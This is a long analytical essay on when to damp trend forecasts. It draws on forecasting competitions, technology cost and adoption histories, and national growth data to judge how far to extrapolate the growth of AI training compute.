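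Differences this small can change with the software or the end date of the series. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) reran the M4 benchmarks in new software and got yearly MASE scores that differed from the published ones by 5.6% for the straight trend and 3.7% for the damped trend. Both scores moved in the same direction, so the gap between the methods changed by only about two percentage points, but the original gap was only 5%. Castle and colleagues found that rankings could switch when they moved the end of the series by a year or so. The results varied about as much in M4 as in M3, although M4 had 35 times as many yearly series.

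Averaging forecasts did at least as well as damping. M4 included a benchmark that took the mean of the no-trend, straight and damped forecasts. Its sMAPE on yearly data was 14.8%, against 15.2% for the damped trend alone. Such an average is a kind of damping, because the no-trend forecast pulls it down. If training compute grows fivefold each year and φ is 0.8, the forecasts for five years ahead are today's level with no trend, 3,125 times that with a straight trend and 76 times with a damped one. Their average on the log scale is 62 times today's level.

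### Theta: halving the slope

The Theta method, which won M3, halves the slope indirectly. It fits a straight line to the whole series, then makes a second version of the series in which every deviation from that line is twice as large. The forecaster extends the line at its full slope, extends the second version flat, and averages the two, so the final forecast rises at half the line's slope.

Theta applies the same reduction to every series, whether its trend is strong or weak. Castle and colleagues built a simpler method on the same idea. It halves the average past change, a fraction they called arbitrary, and it did about as well as Theta. They concluded that forecasters should damp trends or growth rates, and put this first among five principles.

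Others have reproduced Theta's advantage. For the yearly series in M3, the *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) reports an sMAPE of 16.8% for Theta and 17.8% for a no-trend method. For those in M4, the figures are 14.6% and 16.4%. On yearly tourism series, Theta's error was 32.0% and the no-trend method's was 34.1%. A procedure that automatically chooses among smoothing methods, with and without trends, did worse than both, at 36.6%. Theta also remains competitive with modern machine learning. On M4's monthly series, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) found that TimesFM-3, a general forecasting model from Google, matched good methods from 2018 but not the best of them.

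Gardner found Theta's result in M3 peculiar, given how simple the method turned out to be, and noted that it did much worse than the damped trend on a set of telecommunications series. Theta halves every measured trend. This suits a large mixed collection of series, where many trends are partly noise, but can cause large errors when the trends are real.

The problem is greatest for a series that grows exponentially. Suppose compute grows fivefold each year for six years, from 1 to 15,625, and someone applies Theta to the seven raw figures. The fitted line is far too shallow for the latest years because it has to fit the early ones too. Theta's forecast rises at half that line's slope, about 959 units a year, which means growth of 6% next year and 31% in total over five years. No one would use that forecast, but it shows how much a method's success depends on the kind of series it was designed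 for.

### How often the data called for damping

In Gardner and McKenzie's refit of M3, the higher share of damped series, 84%, comes from starting each series with the slope of its first five values. The lower share, 70%, comes from starting with the slope of the whole fitting period. These totals are mostly about monthly and quarterly data. Adding up the yearly entries in their tables gives a more mixed picture:

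| Best fit for M3's yearly series | Starting from the first five years | Starting from the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Damped trend (φ between 0 and 1) | 71% | 57% |
| Straight trend (φ = 1) | 29% | 43% |
| No trend (φ = 0) | 0.2% | 0% |

Between 29% and 43% of yearly series needed no damping, compared with 5% to 21% of monthly ones. Almost all had some trend. In the 1985 test, the software left a larger share of yearly series undamped, about 80%, but that test had only 20 of them.

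The starting point matters because a slope fitted to five early years often predicts the rest of a series poorly, and a φ below 1 lets that slope shrink toward zero. A slope fitted to the whole period needs less correction. Some of the damping in the first column therefore corrects a poor starting slope and gives little evidence about whether today's trend will fade.

There are two other reasons not to read these percentages as the share of trends that fade. The software chose φ to minimise the error one period ahead, not six years ahead. It also often had few observations from which to estimate φ and two other parameters. A yearly series could have as few as 14, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page.

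Gardner and McKenzie also restricted φ to values between 0 and 1, so they could not have found acceleration. A straight trend was the closest available description of any series whose growth was speeding up, so the 29% or 43% must include any such series. The refit can't show how many there were.

This matters particularly for exponential growth, because the method worked in raw units. When a quantity grows fivefold each year, its yearly increase also grows fivefold, so the method would need φ = 5 to reproduce it. Even steady growth of 3% a year requires φ = 1.03, just outside the permitted range. Some of the yearly M3 series that appeared to have straight trends may have been growing by a constant percentage.

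Conversely, a series that adds the same amount every year has a straight trend in raw units but a damped one on a log scale, because its percentage growth is falling. If it goes from 100 to 110 to 120, its growth drops from 10% to 9.1%. For AI compute, the suitable definition of a straight trend is constant percentage growth. By that definition, M3 would have contained more damped series than the table shows, and perhaps some accelerating ones as well.

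### Series that grow by 3% a year

The competition data are mostly ordinary economic and demographic statistics. The first competition used 302 series of company data, 236 of industry data, 319 of macroeconomic data such as national output, and 144 of demographic data. The International Institute of Forecasters lists 245 of M3's 645 yearly series as demographic, more than from any other field, and only 102 as industry series and 146 as series about individual companies or products. M4 drew on the same fields.

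Castle and colleagues found that a simple process can generate data that closely resemble M4's yearly series. The process has average growth of about 3% a year, typical yearly shocks of about 6% and an occasional large jump. A series growing at 3% a year is 19% larger after six years, compared with 15,625 times larger for one growing fivefold each year.

Halving the trend also has very different effects on a series growing 3% a year and one growing fivefold a year. If the 3% series keeps growing, a forecast that halves its growth rate is 8% too low after six years. If growth stops at once, the halved forecast is 9% too high and the straight one 19% too high. Across thousands of such series, it makes sense to risk being 8% too low to avoid being 19% too high. With fivefold growth, a forecast that halves the trend on the log scale is too low by a factor of 125 after six years if growth continues,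 and too high by the same factor if it stops at once. The log-scale argument for a middle forecast still holds, but the competitions included almost no errors this large. In the first competition, the organisers left a few series out of their averages because a method's mean error exceeded 1,000%. Forecasting 3,125 times today's compute when the outcome is 76 times would be an error of about 4,000%.

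Growth was also small compared with noise. In the process that Castle and colleagues fitted to M4, a typical shock was twice as large as a typical year's growth. That makes it hard to tell a real trend from luck, so a forecaster gains by damping every trend. Gardner expects the damped trend to do well on noisy data with inconsistent trends, which he thinks describes most business data. He warns that it may forecast too low for strongly trending series. Unlike the M4 series, training compute has grown quickly compared with its noise, by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year against a plausible error of 0.3 in a single measurement.

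Castle and colleagues tested what happens when growth is faster, by simulating 10,000 series at a time. Each series kept its own average growth rate throughout, so nothing faded, and the forecasts went six years ahead:

| Average growth in the simulation | Theta (half the slope, raw units) | Half the growth rate, mostly in logs | Their full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 13.6% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
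| 3% a year | 16.6% | 14.4% | 13.9% |
| 5% a year | 22.4% | 16.6% | 14.7% |

The full method averages several forecasts that damp in different ways, so it does not depend entirely on the factor of one-half. At 1% growth, all three methods had similar errors. At 5%, halving the growth rate on the log scale gave an error 26% smaller than Theta's, and the full method's error was 11% smaller again. A rise in growth from 1% to 5% a year was enough for a fixed cut to add substantial error. The simulation assumes that trends last, so it measures how much error comes from halving a fast trend that continues, but not whether fast growth fades.

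Real data also support using logs. The benchmark methods in M4 worked in raw units, but Castle and colleagues' simple rule for choosing between raw units and logs selected logs for about 97% of the yearly series. They deliberately made the rule favour logs because that had given better forecasts. On M3's yearly series, taking logs before halving the trend reduced the error from 16.7% to 16.0%. This is the most direct evidence from the competitions that reducing a growth rate works on the log scale as well as in raw units, but it compares two halved trends and doesn't test a halved trend against a straight one.

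Few tests have compared straight and damped exponential trends. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) traces the exponential trend in this family of methods to Pegels, who in 1969 classified trends as absent, linear or exponential. An undamped exponential trend is risky in automatic forecasting because it will overshoot any series that grows by constant amounts. Taylor tried to reduce this risk while keeping the exponential shape by damping the growth factors, an approach Gardner later praised. His 2003 test on M3's 1,428 monthly series gave encouraging results against the established methods. Those forecasts went at most 18 months ahead, on series that rarely grew several-fold, so the case for damping exponential growth over five years must still rest largely on analogy.

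The organisers of M3 and M4 also removed the names of the series and the dates they covered. Castle and colleagues list this as a limitation because it prevented forecasters from using subject knowledge. The competitions therefore show how to forecast from past numbers alone. Someone forecasting AI compute also knows who is buying the chips, how much they have borrowed and which data centres are under construction. The competitions did not test whether such knowledge justifies less damping, but some forecasters have run experiments on that question.

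### Rules for when to damp

In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) tried to write down how experts decide how far to trust a trend. They studied how five forecasting experts worked and turned the results into 99 rules. The rules set the weight on each of four simple forecasts, based on 18 features of the series, such as how stable it has been and whether its recent trend agrees with its long-run trend. One forecast assumes no change, and the other three extrapolate a trend in different ways.

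On 90 yearly series from the first M-competition, the rules reduced the median percentage error by 13% one year ahead and by 42% six years ahead, compared with a plain average of the same four forecasts. They helped most when the trend was strong, the series was stable, uncertainty was low and the forecaster knew the subject well. This is the best evidence in this literature that series with strong trends should be forecast differently from the average series.

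One of the features is how the forecaster expects the causes at work to affect the trend. Armstrong and Collopy (1993) defined five labels for this in *Causal Forces*. A growth force pushes a series up and a decay force pushes it down, whatever its past trend. A supporting force pushes in the direction of the past trend, and an opposing force pushes against it. A regressing force pulls the series back towards some normal value, as with the share of births that are boys.

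The labels lead to the rule that forecasters should not extrapolate a trend that runs contrary to the causal forces. If sales of a product have risen for three years but everything known about the market points to decline, the forecaster should assume no change. Armstrong and Collopy tested this rule on 20 contrary series by comparing a no-change forecast with Holt's straight trend. The no-change forecast had a median error 18% smaller one year ahead and 40% smaller six years ahead. On four further data sets, the reductions were 17% for short-range forecasts and 43% for long-range ones.

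These gains are around four times as large as those from damping in M3 and M4, although the error measures differ. Identifying which trends to distrust seems to improve forecasts much more than damping every trend slightly. But the comparison somewhat overstates the rule's advantage, because it covers only the series in which someone had already seen a reason for the trend to fail.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) put the advice into a checklist of 28 guidelines in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*. The rule is to be conservative, which they define as staying consistent with everything known about the past and present. Of the 105 papers they found with experimental comparisons, 102 supported the guidelines. Ignoring a single guideline increased forecast error by more than 40% on average. That average covers many kinds of advice, such as combining forecasts and avoiding bias, so it doesn't isolate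 the effect of damping.

Four of the guidelines say when to be cautious about a trend. According to them, a forecaster should damp when:

- the series is variable or unstable;
- the past trend conflicts with the causal forces, in which case the forecaster should damp heavily or ignore the trend;
- the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back;
- the short-term and long-term trends point in different directions.

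Gardner agrees with the first of these but would let a statistical fit decide how much to damp, because people find it hard to judge how much instability is too much. To apply the guideline about causal forces, a forecaster has to predict a change in those forces or notice it as it happens. The forecaster also has to decide how long a trend may defy expectations before the expectations are considered wrong. Gardner considers the guideline about distance too cautious. When he forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, mergers or changes in airline policy often leave him with less relevant history than the forecast needs, but he still has good reasons to expect growth throughout. He knows of no evidence for the last guideline.

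A more basic objection to choosing methods case by case is that it may not improve forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie wrote in their M3 paper that attempts to pick the right method for each series, including ones that used expert systems, had not yet produced better forecasts than applying the damped trend to everything. Collopy and Armstrong's results don't refute this, because they compared their rules with a plain average of four methods, not with the damped trend. Their rules also need a person to judge the features of each series. That person may have a stake in the answer, and people who work in a fast-growing industry can usually find reasons to expect growth.

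### Which label fits AI compute

Under the four guidelines, a five-year forecast of training compute would need little damping. The trend has been steady since 2020, which is slightly longer than the forecast period. Compute has grown in both the short and the long term, and few people expect the largest training runs to shrink. A ten-year forecast would fail the guideline about distance. So would a forecast of the Epoch Capabilities Index more than about two years ahead, if it relied on the faster trend since September 2024.

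The answer depends heavily on the guideline about causal forces, though, and on that one people can reasonably disagree. Arguments exist for four of the five labels:

| Label | Argument for applying it to training compute | What the forecaster should do |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Developers want larger runs, and chips keep improving | Extrapolate the trend |
| Supporting | Growth brings in customers and investors, who pay for more growth | Extrapolate, but expect a fall to feed on itself |
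| Opposing | Each increase costs more than the last and takes longer to build | Damp heavily or assume no change |
| Regressing | Spending cannot outgrow revenue indefinitely | Fade the growth rate towards a sustainable one |

Whether a force is labelled "growth" or "supporting" makes no difference to the forecast while compute is rising, but it does after a setback. If the largest training run failed to get bigger for two years, a growth force would imply that its size should soon start rising again, while a supporting force would imply that the stall could continue, because the confidence that had led people to fund the growth would be gone. The cycle of compute and revenue that OpenAI describes is a supporting force. Nothing in it restarts growth once growth has stopped, so it is a weaker reason for confidence than it may appear.

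A larger difficulty is that the labels describe the direction of a series, while people who argue about damping AI forecasts mostly disagree about its speed. Almost everyone could accept the label "growth" for the level of training compute, whether compute grew by 30% a year or fivefold. But a forecaster who labels the growth rate instead may well choose "regressing", because fivefold annual growth is far above the normal growth rate of budgets or chip performance. The same facts can therefore lead to a straight forecast or a damped one, depending on which quantity the forecaster labels.

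Armstrong and Collopy later suggested splitting a series that faces conflicting forces into parts that each face one kind of force, and forecasting the parts separately. For training compute, one part would be hardware improvement and another would be spending, but a growth label is fairly safe only for hardware. Spending has driven most of the growth, so the five-year forecast would still depend mainly on whether investment in AI is more like a growth force, which would resume after a bad year, or a supporting force, which might not.

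## Other technologies whose growth was sustained by investment

Chips, solar panels and other technologies that people paid to improve resemble AI compute more than most series in the forecasting competitions do. Their costs have fallen at fairly steady rates for decades, and straight-trend forecasts of those costs show little bias for about ten years ahead. Forecasts of how much of a technology people will build have been much less reliable, with some too high and others too low. Training compute is more like the amount built than the cost, because its growth depends mostly on how much companies spend.

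### Straight trends in cost

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost or price data on 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to polyester and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Solar modules became about 10% cheaper a year, transistors 39% and DNA sequencing 57%. Sequencing improved the fastest of these, at 2.3-fold a year, compared with fivefold annual growth in training compute.

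Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the same every year, so the forecast is a straight line on a log scale. Shocks last, so if a technology gets cheaper faster than expected one year, every later forecast starts from the lower cost.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from each past date using only the data available at the time. They estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

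The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this. A damped forecast with φ = 0.8 would have predicted only 3.7 years' worth of progress over those 11 years, so on average it would have been far too pessimistic.

That doesn't prove that a straight trend has the smallest errors, because Farmer and Lafond did not test a damped one, and a biased forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Five yearly changes give a poor estimate of the drift. In a typical series of theirs, the yearly shocks are about as large as the drift. If shocks are that large and correlated in the way they found, cutting the drift measured from five changes by about a quarter would minimise the squared error. With 16 yearly changes, the longest and most accurate window in their main comparison,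 the best cut is only about a tenth. Both cuts are forms of shrinkage, not damping. The best cuts for the competition data were larger, partly because those data were noisier.

### A wider range instead of a lower line

Farmer and Lafond hedge too, but they leave the central forecast alone and widen the range around it. If the shocks are independent, with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the expected squared error h years ahead is roughly:

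K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second comes from a slight error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. With m = 5, a typical forecast error is about three times as large five years ahead as one year ahead, and about nine times as large 20 years ahead.

The actual squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. The model matched them once Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each shock carry over into the following year. This carryover is a weak form of momentum. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, but the effect doesn't last beyond that second year or change the drift. The momentum may be weaker than 63% implies, because direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 25%.

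Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond's central forecast continued the 10% annual decline, to about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95% range of roughly $0.02 to $1.13. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

For training compute, the same method gives very different forecasts from damping. Suppose compute grows fivefold each year, a forecaster has six yearly changes to work from, and a typical yearly shock is a factor of two (an invented figure). The central forecast for five years ahead is 3,125 times today's level, with a two-thirds chance of landing between about 390 and 25,000 times. The damped forecast with φ = 0.8 is 76 times today's level, and the chance of ending below that is about 4%. If the trend instead had a one-in-five chance of stopping each year, the chance of ending below 76 times would be 49%.

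A symmetric range suits costs, which can turn out higher or lower than forecast. It works poorly for a series whose main risk is that investment stops, because it makes an outcome 40 times above the forecast as likely as one 40 times below it.

### Forecasts of how much people build

Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, but they extrapolated solar energy's growth anyway to add perspective. Solar had grown 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and if that continued, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. It supplied 2.4% of useful energy in 2024, according to Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). That share would have to double every year to reach 20% by 2027, though the two works measure energy differently.

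*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) connects cost to production through Wright's law, under which each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by a fixed percentage. Cost therefore falls exponentially while production grows exponentially, and falls more slowly when that growth slows. In tests on about 6,000 past forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, the errors matched those the method predicts.

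These tests used actual production, so nobody had to forecast it. For the future, Way and colleagues had to assume a path for production, and growth slows even in their fastest scenario. Solar, wind and batteries grow at somewhat less than their historical rates for about a decade, then slow to 2% a year, the assumed growth of demand for energy services. This long-run rate has an economic justification, unlike the default of zero in standard damping.

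Wagenvoort tested damping more directly, on the spread of 120 technologies. One of the curves in the comparison, the Gompertz curve, loses a fixed fraction of its growth rate each year. On a log scale it is the same curve as a damped trend that fades to zero. Wagenvoort's preferred curve, Bertalanffy–Richards, slows according to how close the technology is to its ceiling:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − (level / ceiling)^(2/3))

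Growth on this curve is 5% below its initial rate when the technology has reached 1% of its ceiling, 22% below at one-tenth and 63% below at half. The table shows how the two methods did when they had data only up to a given stage:

| Share of ceiling reached at the forecast date | Typical error, ceiling-based curve | Typical error, damped curve | Median bias, ceiling-based curve | Median bias, damped curve |
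|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | factor of 2.5 | factor of 2.7 | 7% too low | 47% too low |
| 10% | factor of 2.1 | factor of 1.9 | 7% too high | 28% too low |
| 25% | factor of 1.8 | factor of 1.5 | 12% too high | 12% too low |
| 50% | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.3 | 35% too high | 13% too high |

The damped curve had the smaller typical error at three of the four stages, although its forecasts were clearly too low at two of those. Wagenvoort counts the low bias against the curve because it only offsets errors caused by noise. The curve's ranges were also much too narrow. But for someone who wants a single number with a small expected error, a low bias that offsets other errors is useful.

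The comparison can't show whether to damp at all, because neither curve is a straight trend. Wagenvoort also included only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their ceiling, so every series had slowed by the end. The early data are more informative. Over the first tenth of their eventual spread, 89% of the technologies showed no significant change in growth rate. Some of these series have only five or six early observations, too few to reveal a mild slowdown. Still, a forecaster who sees steady growth usually can't tell whether the ceiling is ten times the current level or a thousand times.

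### Solar power and the flat projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected for years that annual solar installations would stop growing. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* examines Auke Hoekstra's chart, which compares these projections with what companies built. Each year the agency raised its starting point to the latest figure, then drew a nearly flat line from there. Hannam (2026) reports in *Chart of the Day* that the underestimates have continued long enough to feature in a new book.

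In the central scenario of one earlier edition of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook*, the world adds 144 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity a year through 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. The world actually added 800 GW in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Solar alone accounted for 605 GW, up 12% from about 540 GW in 2024 (pv magazine USA, 2026).

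Cost projections were also too pessimistic. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, or 80% over the decade, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection. Many of the models limited how fast solar could spread or set minimum costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums.

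The scenarios' assumptions about policy are part of the explanation. The agency's Current Policies Scenario, for example, counts only measures already in place, so it leaves out future renewals of the kind of subsidies and targets that helped solar grow. A forecaster of AI growth who counted only data centres already under construction would make a similar mistake, because growth would seem to stop when those projects finished.

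The agency has long maintained that the *Outlook*'s scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead and are not forecasts. Comparing them with the outcome is therefore unfair if governments change those policies. Way and colleagues likewise note that modellers call their results "projections" to signal that no one should use them as forecasts, but investors and officials do so anyway.

This defence doesn't apply to forecasters who were trying to predict the outcome. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 124–157 GW of new solar in 2021, and it later raised its estimate to 160–209 GW. PV Tech reports that BloombergNEF said its forecasts had almost always been close to the actual trajectory or significantly below it.

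For a series growing as fast as solar, flat additions amount to heavy damping. A rough calculation shows how different amounts of damping would have performed. Wagenvoort puts solar's share of useful energy at 0.04% in 2010, so it rose about 60-fold by 2024. The forecasts below start from Farmer and Lafond's growth rate for solar, minus 2.6% a year for the growth of energy use as a whole:

| Forecast made from 2010 | Solar's share in 2024, relative to 2010 |
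|---|---|
| φ = 0.8 | 3.5 times |
| φ = 0.9 | 10 times |
| φ = 0.98 | 53 times |
| Straight trend | 99 times |
| Actual outcome | about 60 times |

The straight trend was too high by a factor of 1.7, while φ = 0.8 was too low by a factor of 17. Very light damping came closest. This is not a fair blind test, since the growth rate includes three years after 2010 and solar is an obvious choice only in hindsight. Still, it shows that heavy damping can produce forecasts that are far too low when a fast trend lasts.

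The agency's latest numbers still show flat annual additions. In the 2025 *Outlook*, additions average 540 GW a year through 2035, the same as in 2024, pv magazine reports. The agency reasons that grids will struggle to absorb so much solar power. In November 2026 it forecast 3.6 terawatts of new solar over 2026 to 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). That is 600 GW a year, almost exactly the amount added in 2025. The November numbers come from the agency's annual report on renewables, and the agency calls them forecasts on the IEA's *Renewable electricity* (2026) page.

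The flat forecast may be right this time. Solar grew 12% in 2025, far below its historical rate, and Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* indicates that renewable installations as a whole will fall this year. China built 61% of the new solar capacity in 2025, so the total depends heavily on its decisions. But forecasters who predict a plateau every year will eventually be right, and anyone who relied on their earlier predictions would have missed most of the growth.

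### Moore's law

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Chipmakers kept close to that pace for decades by putting more and more effort into it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the work estimated that each researcher's productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

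The industry also coordinated its investment. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers maintained a shared roadmap of what each future generation of chips would require and when. A lithography company could start developing a machine years before customers needed it, with some confidence that the rest of the industry would be ready at the same time. Factories became more expensive too, and a leading-edge one now costs $20 billion or more.

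A trend can therefore stay straight on a log scale only because investment keeps rising. Bloom and colleagues define growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Here, companies kept the trend straight by hiring more researchers as productivity fell by 6.8% a year. If the number of researchers had stopped rising, the growth rate would also have fallen by 6.8% a year, which is a damped trend with φ = 0.93.

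The chip industry is the best precedent for the argument that deliberate investment can hold off damping. Chipmakers had to increase their research effort by about 7% a year, which an industry can do for 40 years without coming to dominate the economy. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI developers are tripling or quadrupling their spending on compute each year. At that rate, they will reach financial limits much sooner if they try to keep their trend straight by increasing investment.

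Some measures of chip progress stopped growing while others continued. Intel's first Pentium processors ran at about 60 megahertz in 1993, and by 2004 the company sold one that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, an increase of about 45% a year. The rise then nearly stopped because smaller transistors no longer saved enough power to offset faster switching, so quicker chips overheated. More than 20 years later, the fastest desktop processors run at less than twice the 2004 speed.

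When clock speeds stalled in 2004, companies kept investing in chips, but they spent the money on putting several processor cores on each one, and transistor counts kept rising. A forecaster who expected clock speeds to keep climbing because of the industry's huge budgets and unbroken record would have been badly wrong. Growth in training compute could stall in a similar way if developers found a better use for their chips than larger training runs.

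### Nuclear power, a trend that stopped

Around 1974, nuclear power looked much as solar does now. It was growing by about 30% a year, with strong support from governments and utilities. Wagenvoort applied the ceiling-based method to the data available in that year, and its median forecast for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy, while the actual figure was about 2,500. The median forecast was more than four times too high even though the method allows for a slowdown, but the outcome was just within the 95% range.

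Growth in nuclear power fell after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It fell again after Chernobyl in 1986, from about 15% a year to 5%. Nuclear's share of useful energy levelled off around 1995. These sharp drops are closer to McKenzie and Gardner's model of trends that break at unpredictable times than to a smoothly fading curve. The slowdown was visible in the data by 1984, and a forecast made then would have been reasonably accurate.

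Wagenvoort attributes the drops to accidents and the regulation that followed. Rising costs had also been a warning sign. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year, and for several decades experts' forecasts of US plant costs were too low by a factor of about three. Way and colleagues point out that solar, wind and batteries have expanded about as fast as nuclear did in the 1970s, but with falling costs.

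On this point AI compute is more like solar, because chips deliver more computing per dollar over time. The comparison is less reassuring for the largest training runs. Cheaper operations make bigger runs easier to justify, but someone still has to pay the total cost, which has risen steeply.

### The technologies missing from the data

Researchers mostly study technologies that succeeded, which makes extrapolating a straight trend look safer than it is. Way and colleagues write that for the vast majority of technologies, inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for instance, has become no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

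Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity. They judged improvement over the whole record, even the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which trends would continue. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with random halves of the data, but this check can't remove the selection bias because all the technologies in each half had already passed the same filter.

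Suppose 100 technologies improve steadily for ten years and half of them then stop. If a database keeps mainly the ones that went on improving, straight-line forecasts tested on it will look almost unbiased. But a forecaster who extended the straight trend in year ten would be wrong for half of the 100.

The bias is probably worse for production than for cost, because a product that never finds a market leaves few sales figures and is less likely to enter the database. Wagenvoort's requirement that a technology reach 80% of its ceiling also excludes any that stalled early and then disappeared. These missing cases matter most for AI, where the question is how often a fast trend ends earlier than expected. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped do little to answer it, since most of them barely improved over the whole record and so never had a fast trend.

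## Whether fast growth lasts in countries, companies and investment booms

Countries stay in the statistics after their growth stops, so national records avoid much of the selection problem in data on technologies. Only about a third of a country's unusually fast growth in one decade carries over to the next, and companies that grow very fast rarely keep it up for five years. Both patterns are evidence for damping, even though governments and investors were often paying to sustain the growth. But training compute has grown much faster than any economy or large company, so it may not be comparable to them.

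### How much of a fast decade carries over

*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compared growth in output per person across as many as 142 countries between 1950 and 2010. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next was between 0.24 and 0.36. A correlation of 1 would mean that fast-growing countries always stayed fast, and 0 would mean that past growth was no help in predicting later growth. When a decade separated the two periods, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.28.

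The best forecast therefore kept about 30% of the gap between a country's past growth and the world average of roughly 2% a year. A country that had grown 8% a year would be forecast to grow 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.8%, a year over the next decade.

These figures compare decades, but they can be roughly converted to the annual damping parameter. If the gap between a country's growth and the average shrank by a fifth each year (φ = 0.8), while new shocks kept opening new gaps, neighbouring decades would have a correlation of about 0.29, so φ = 0.8 fits national growth fairly well. It fits less well over longer periods, because with a decade in between the correlation would be only 0.03, well below the actual figures. Some differences between countries therefore last much longer.

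Fast growth also persists more than slow growth. Between 1980 and 2011, countries growing faster than average kept, over the following decade, 44% of the gap between their growth rate and the average, while slower-growing countries kept only 7%. By the same conversion, 44% corresponds to a φ of about 0.87. For a quantity growing fivefold a year, this φ would raise the five-year forecast from 76 to about 220 times today's level.

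A straight trend works well for a country that is already growing at a normal rate. Denmark grew 1.9% a year before the First World War. Pritchett and Summers extended that rate from 1910 to 2010, and the result was within about 1% of the actual figure. Danish growth was already close to the mean, so regression to the mean would have changed it little.

### China since 2013

Pritchett and Summers used their results to forecast growth in China, where output per person had risen 9.7% a year in the 2000s. They also allowed for poorer countries growing faster, and got 5.0% a year for 2013 to 2023. The World Bank figures in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China* show that it actually grew 5.7% a year:

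| Assumption about growth per person from 2013 | Annual growth | Error in the forecast level for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at the rate of the 2000s | 9.7% | 46% too high |
| Growth slows to 7% | 7.0% | 13% too high |
| Pritchett and Summers' regression | 5.0% | 6% too low |
| Growth falls to the world average at once | 2.0% | 30% too low |

The regression did best of the four, and extending the old trend did worst. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did even better over a shorter period, although Pritchett and Summers thought its forecasts assumed too much persistence. In 2013 it expected China to grow 6.5% a year from 2014 to 2018, and China grew 6.4% a year. Economists who knew China and expected a mild slowdown beat a formula that used only past growth and income.

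Pritchett and Summers also made a 20-year forecast of 3.9% a year, which now looks too low. Output per person grew 5.1% in 2024 and, according to TrendForce's *China* (2026), 5.1% again in 2025. For the forecast to be right, growth per person would have to average only about 1.4% a year from 2026 to 2033. The IMF projects that total output will still grow 3.4% in 2030, according to Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of China* (2026). The 7% assumption is further off, since it would now require growth of 9.2% a year.

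China's growth has slowed gradually, apart from swings during the pandemic. It fell from 13.6% in 2007 to 7.1% in 2013 and 5.7% in 2019. Pritchett and Summers thought China was more likely than most countries to suffer a sudden drop, because its businesses depended so heavily on officials' discretion, but that hasn't happened so far.

### Growth that comes from adding inputs

Pritchett and Summers did not try to explain why growth would slow, but the economist Paul Krugman had given a reason 20 years earlier in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994). He compared the fast-growing Asian economies with the Soviet Union of the 1950s. Both had grown mainly by putting more people and machinery to work, not by using them more efficiently. Singapore's economy grew 8.5% a year from 1966 to 1990, according to an extract in The Irish Times' *Fading smiles on the faces of the tigers*. Over the same period,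 the share of Singaporeans in work rose from 27% to 51% and investment rose from 11% to more than 40% of output, and neither share could double again.

The argument rests on a standard equation:

output growth = a × capital growth + (1 − a) × labour growth + efficiency growth

Here a is capital's share of income. Suppose a is 0.4, capital grows 12% a year, labour grows 4% and efficiency does not improve. Output then grows 7.2%. But capital is growing faster than the output that funds it, so the country must invest a larger share of its output each year to keep capital growing at 12%. Once that share stops rising, capital growth falls until it matches output growth. In this example both end up at 4%, the growth rate of labour, and output per worker stops growing.

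This argument supports damping and also gives a long-run rate, but it implies only light damping. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, excess growth in the textbook growth model shrinks by only about 5% a year once the investment share has settled, which is a φ of about 0.95. National growth has faded faster than that, so diminishing returns are probably not the main reason that fast growth ends.

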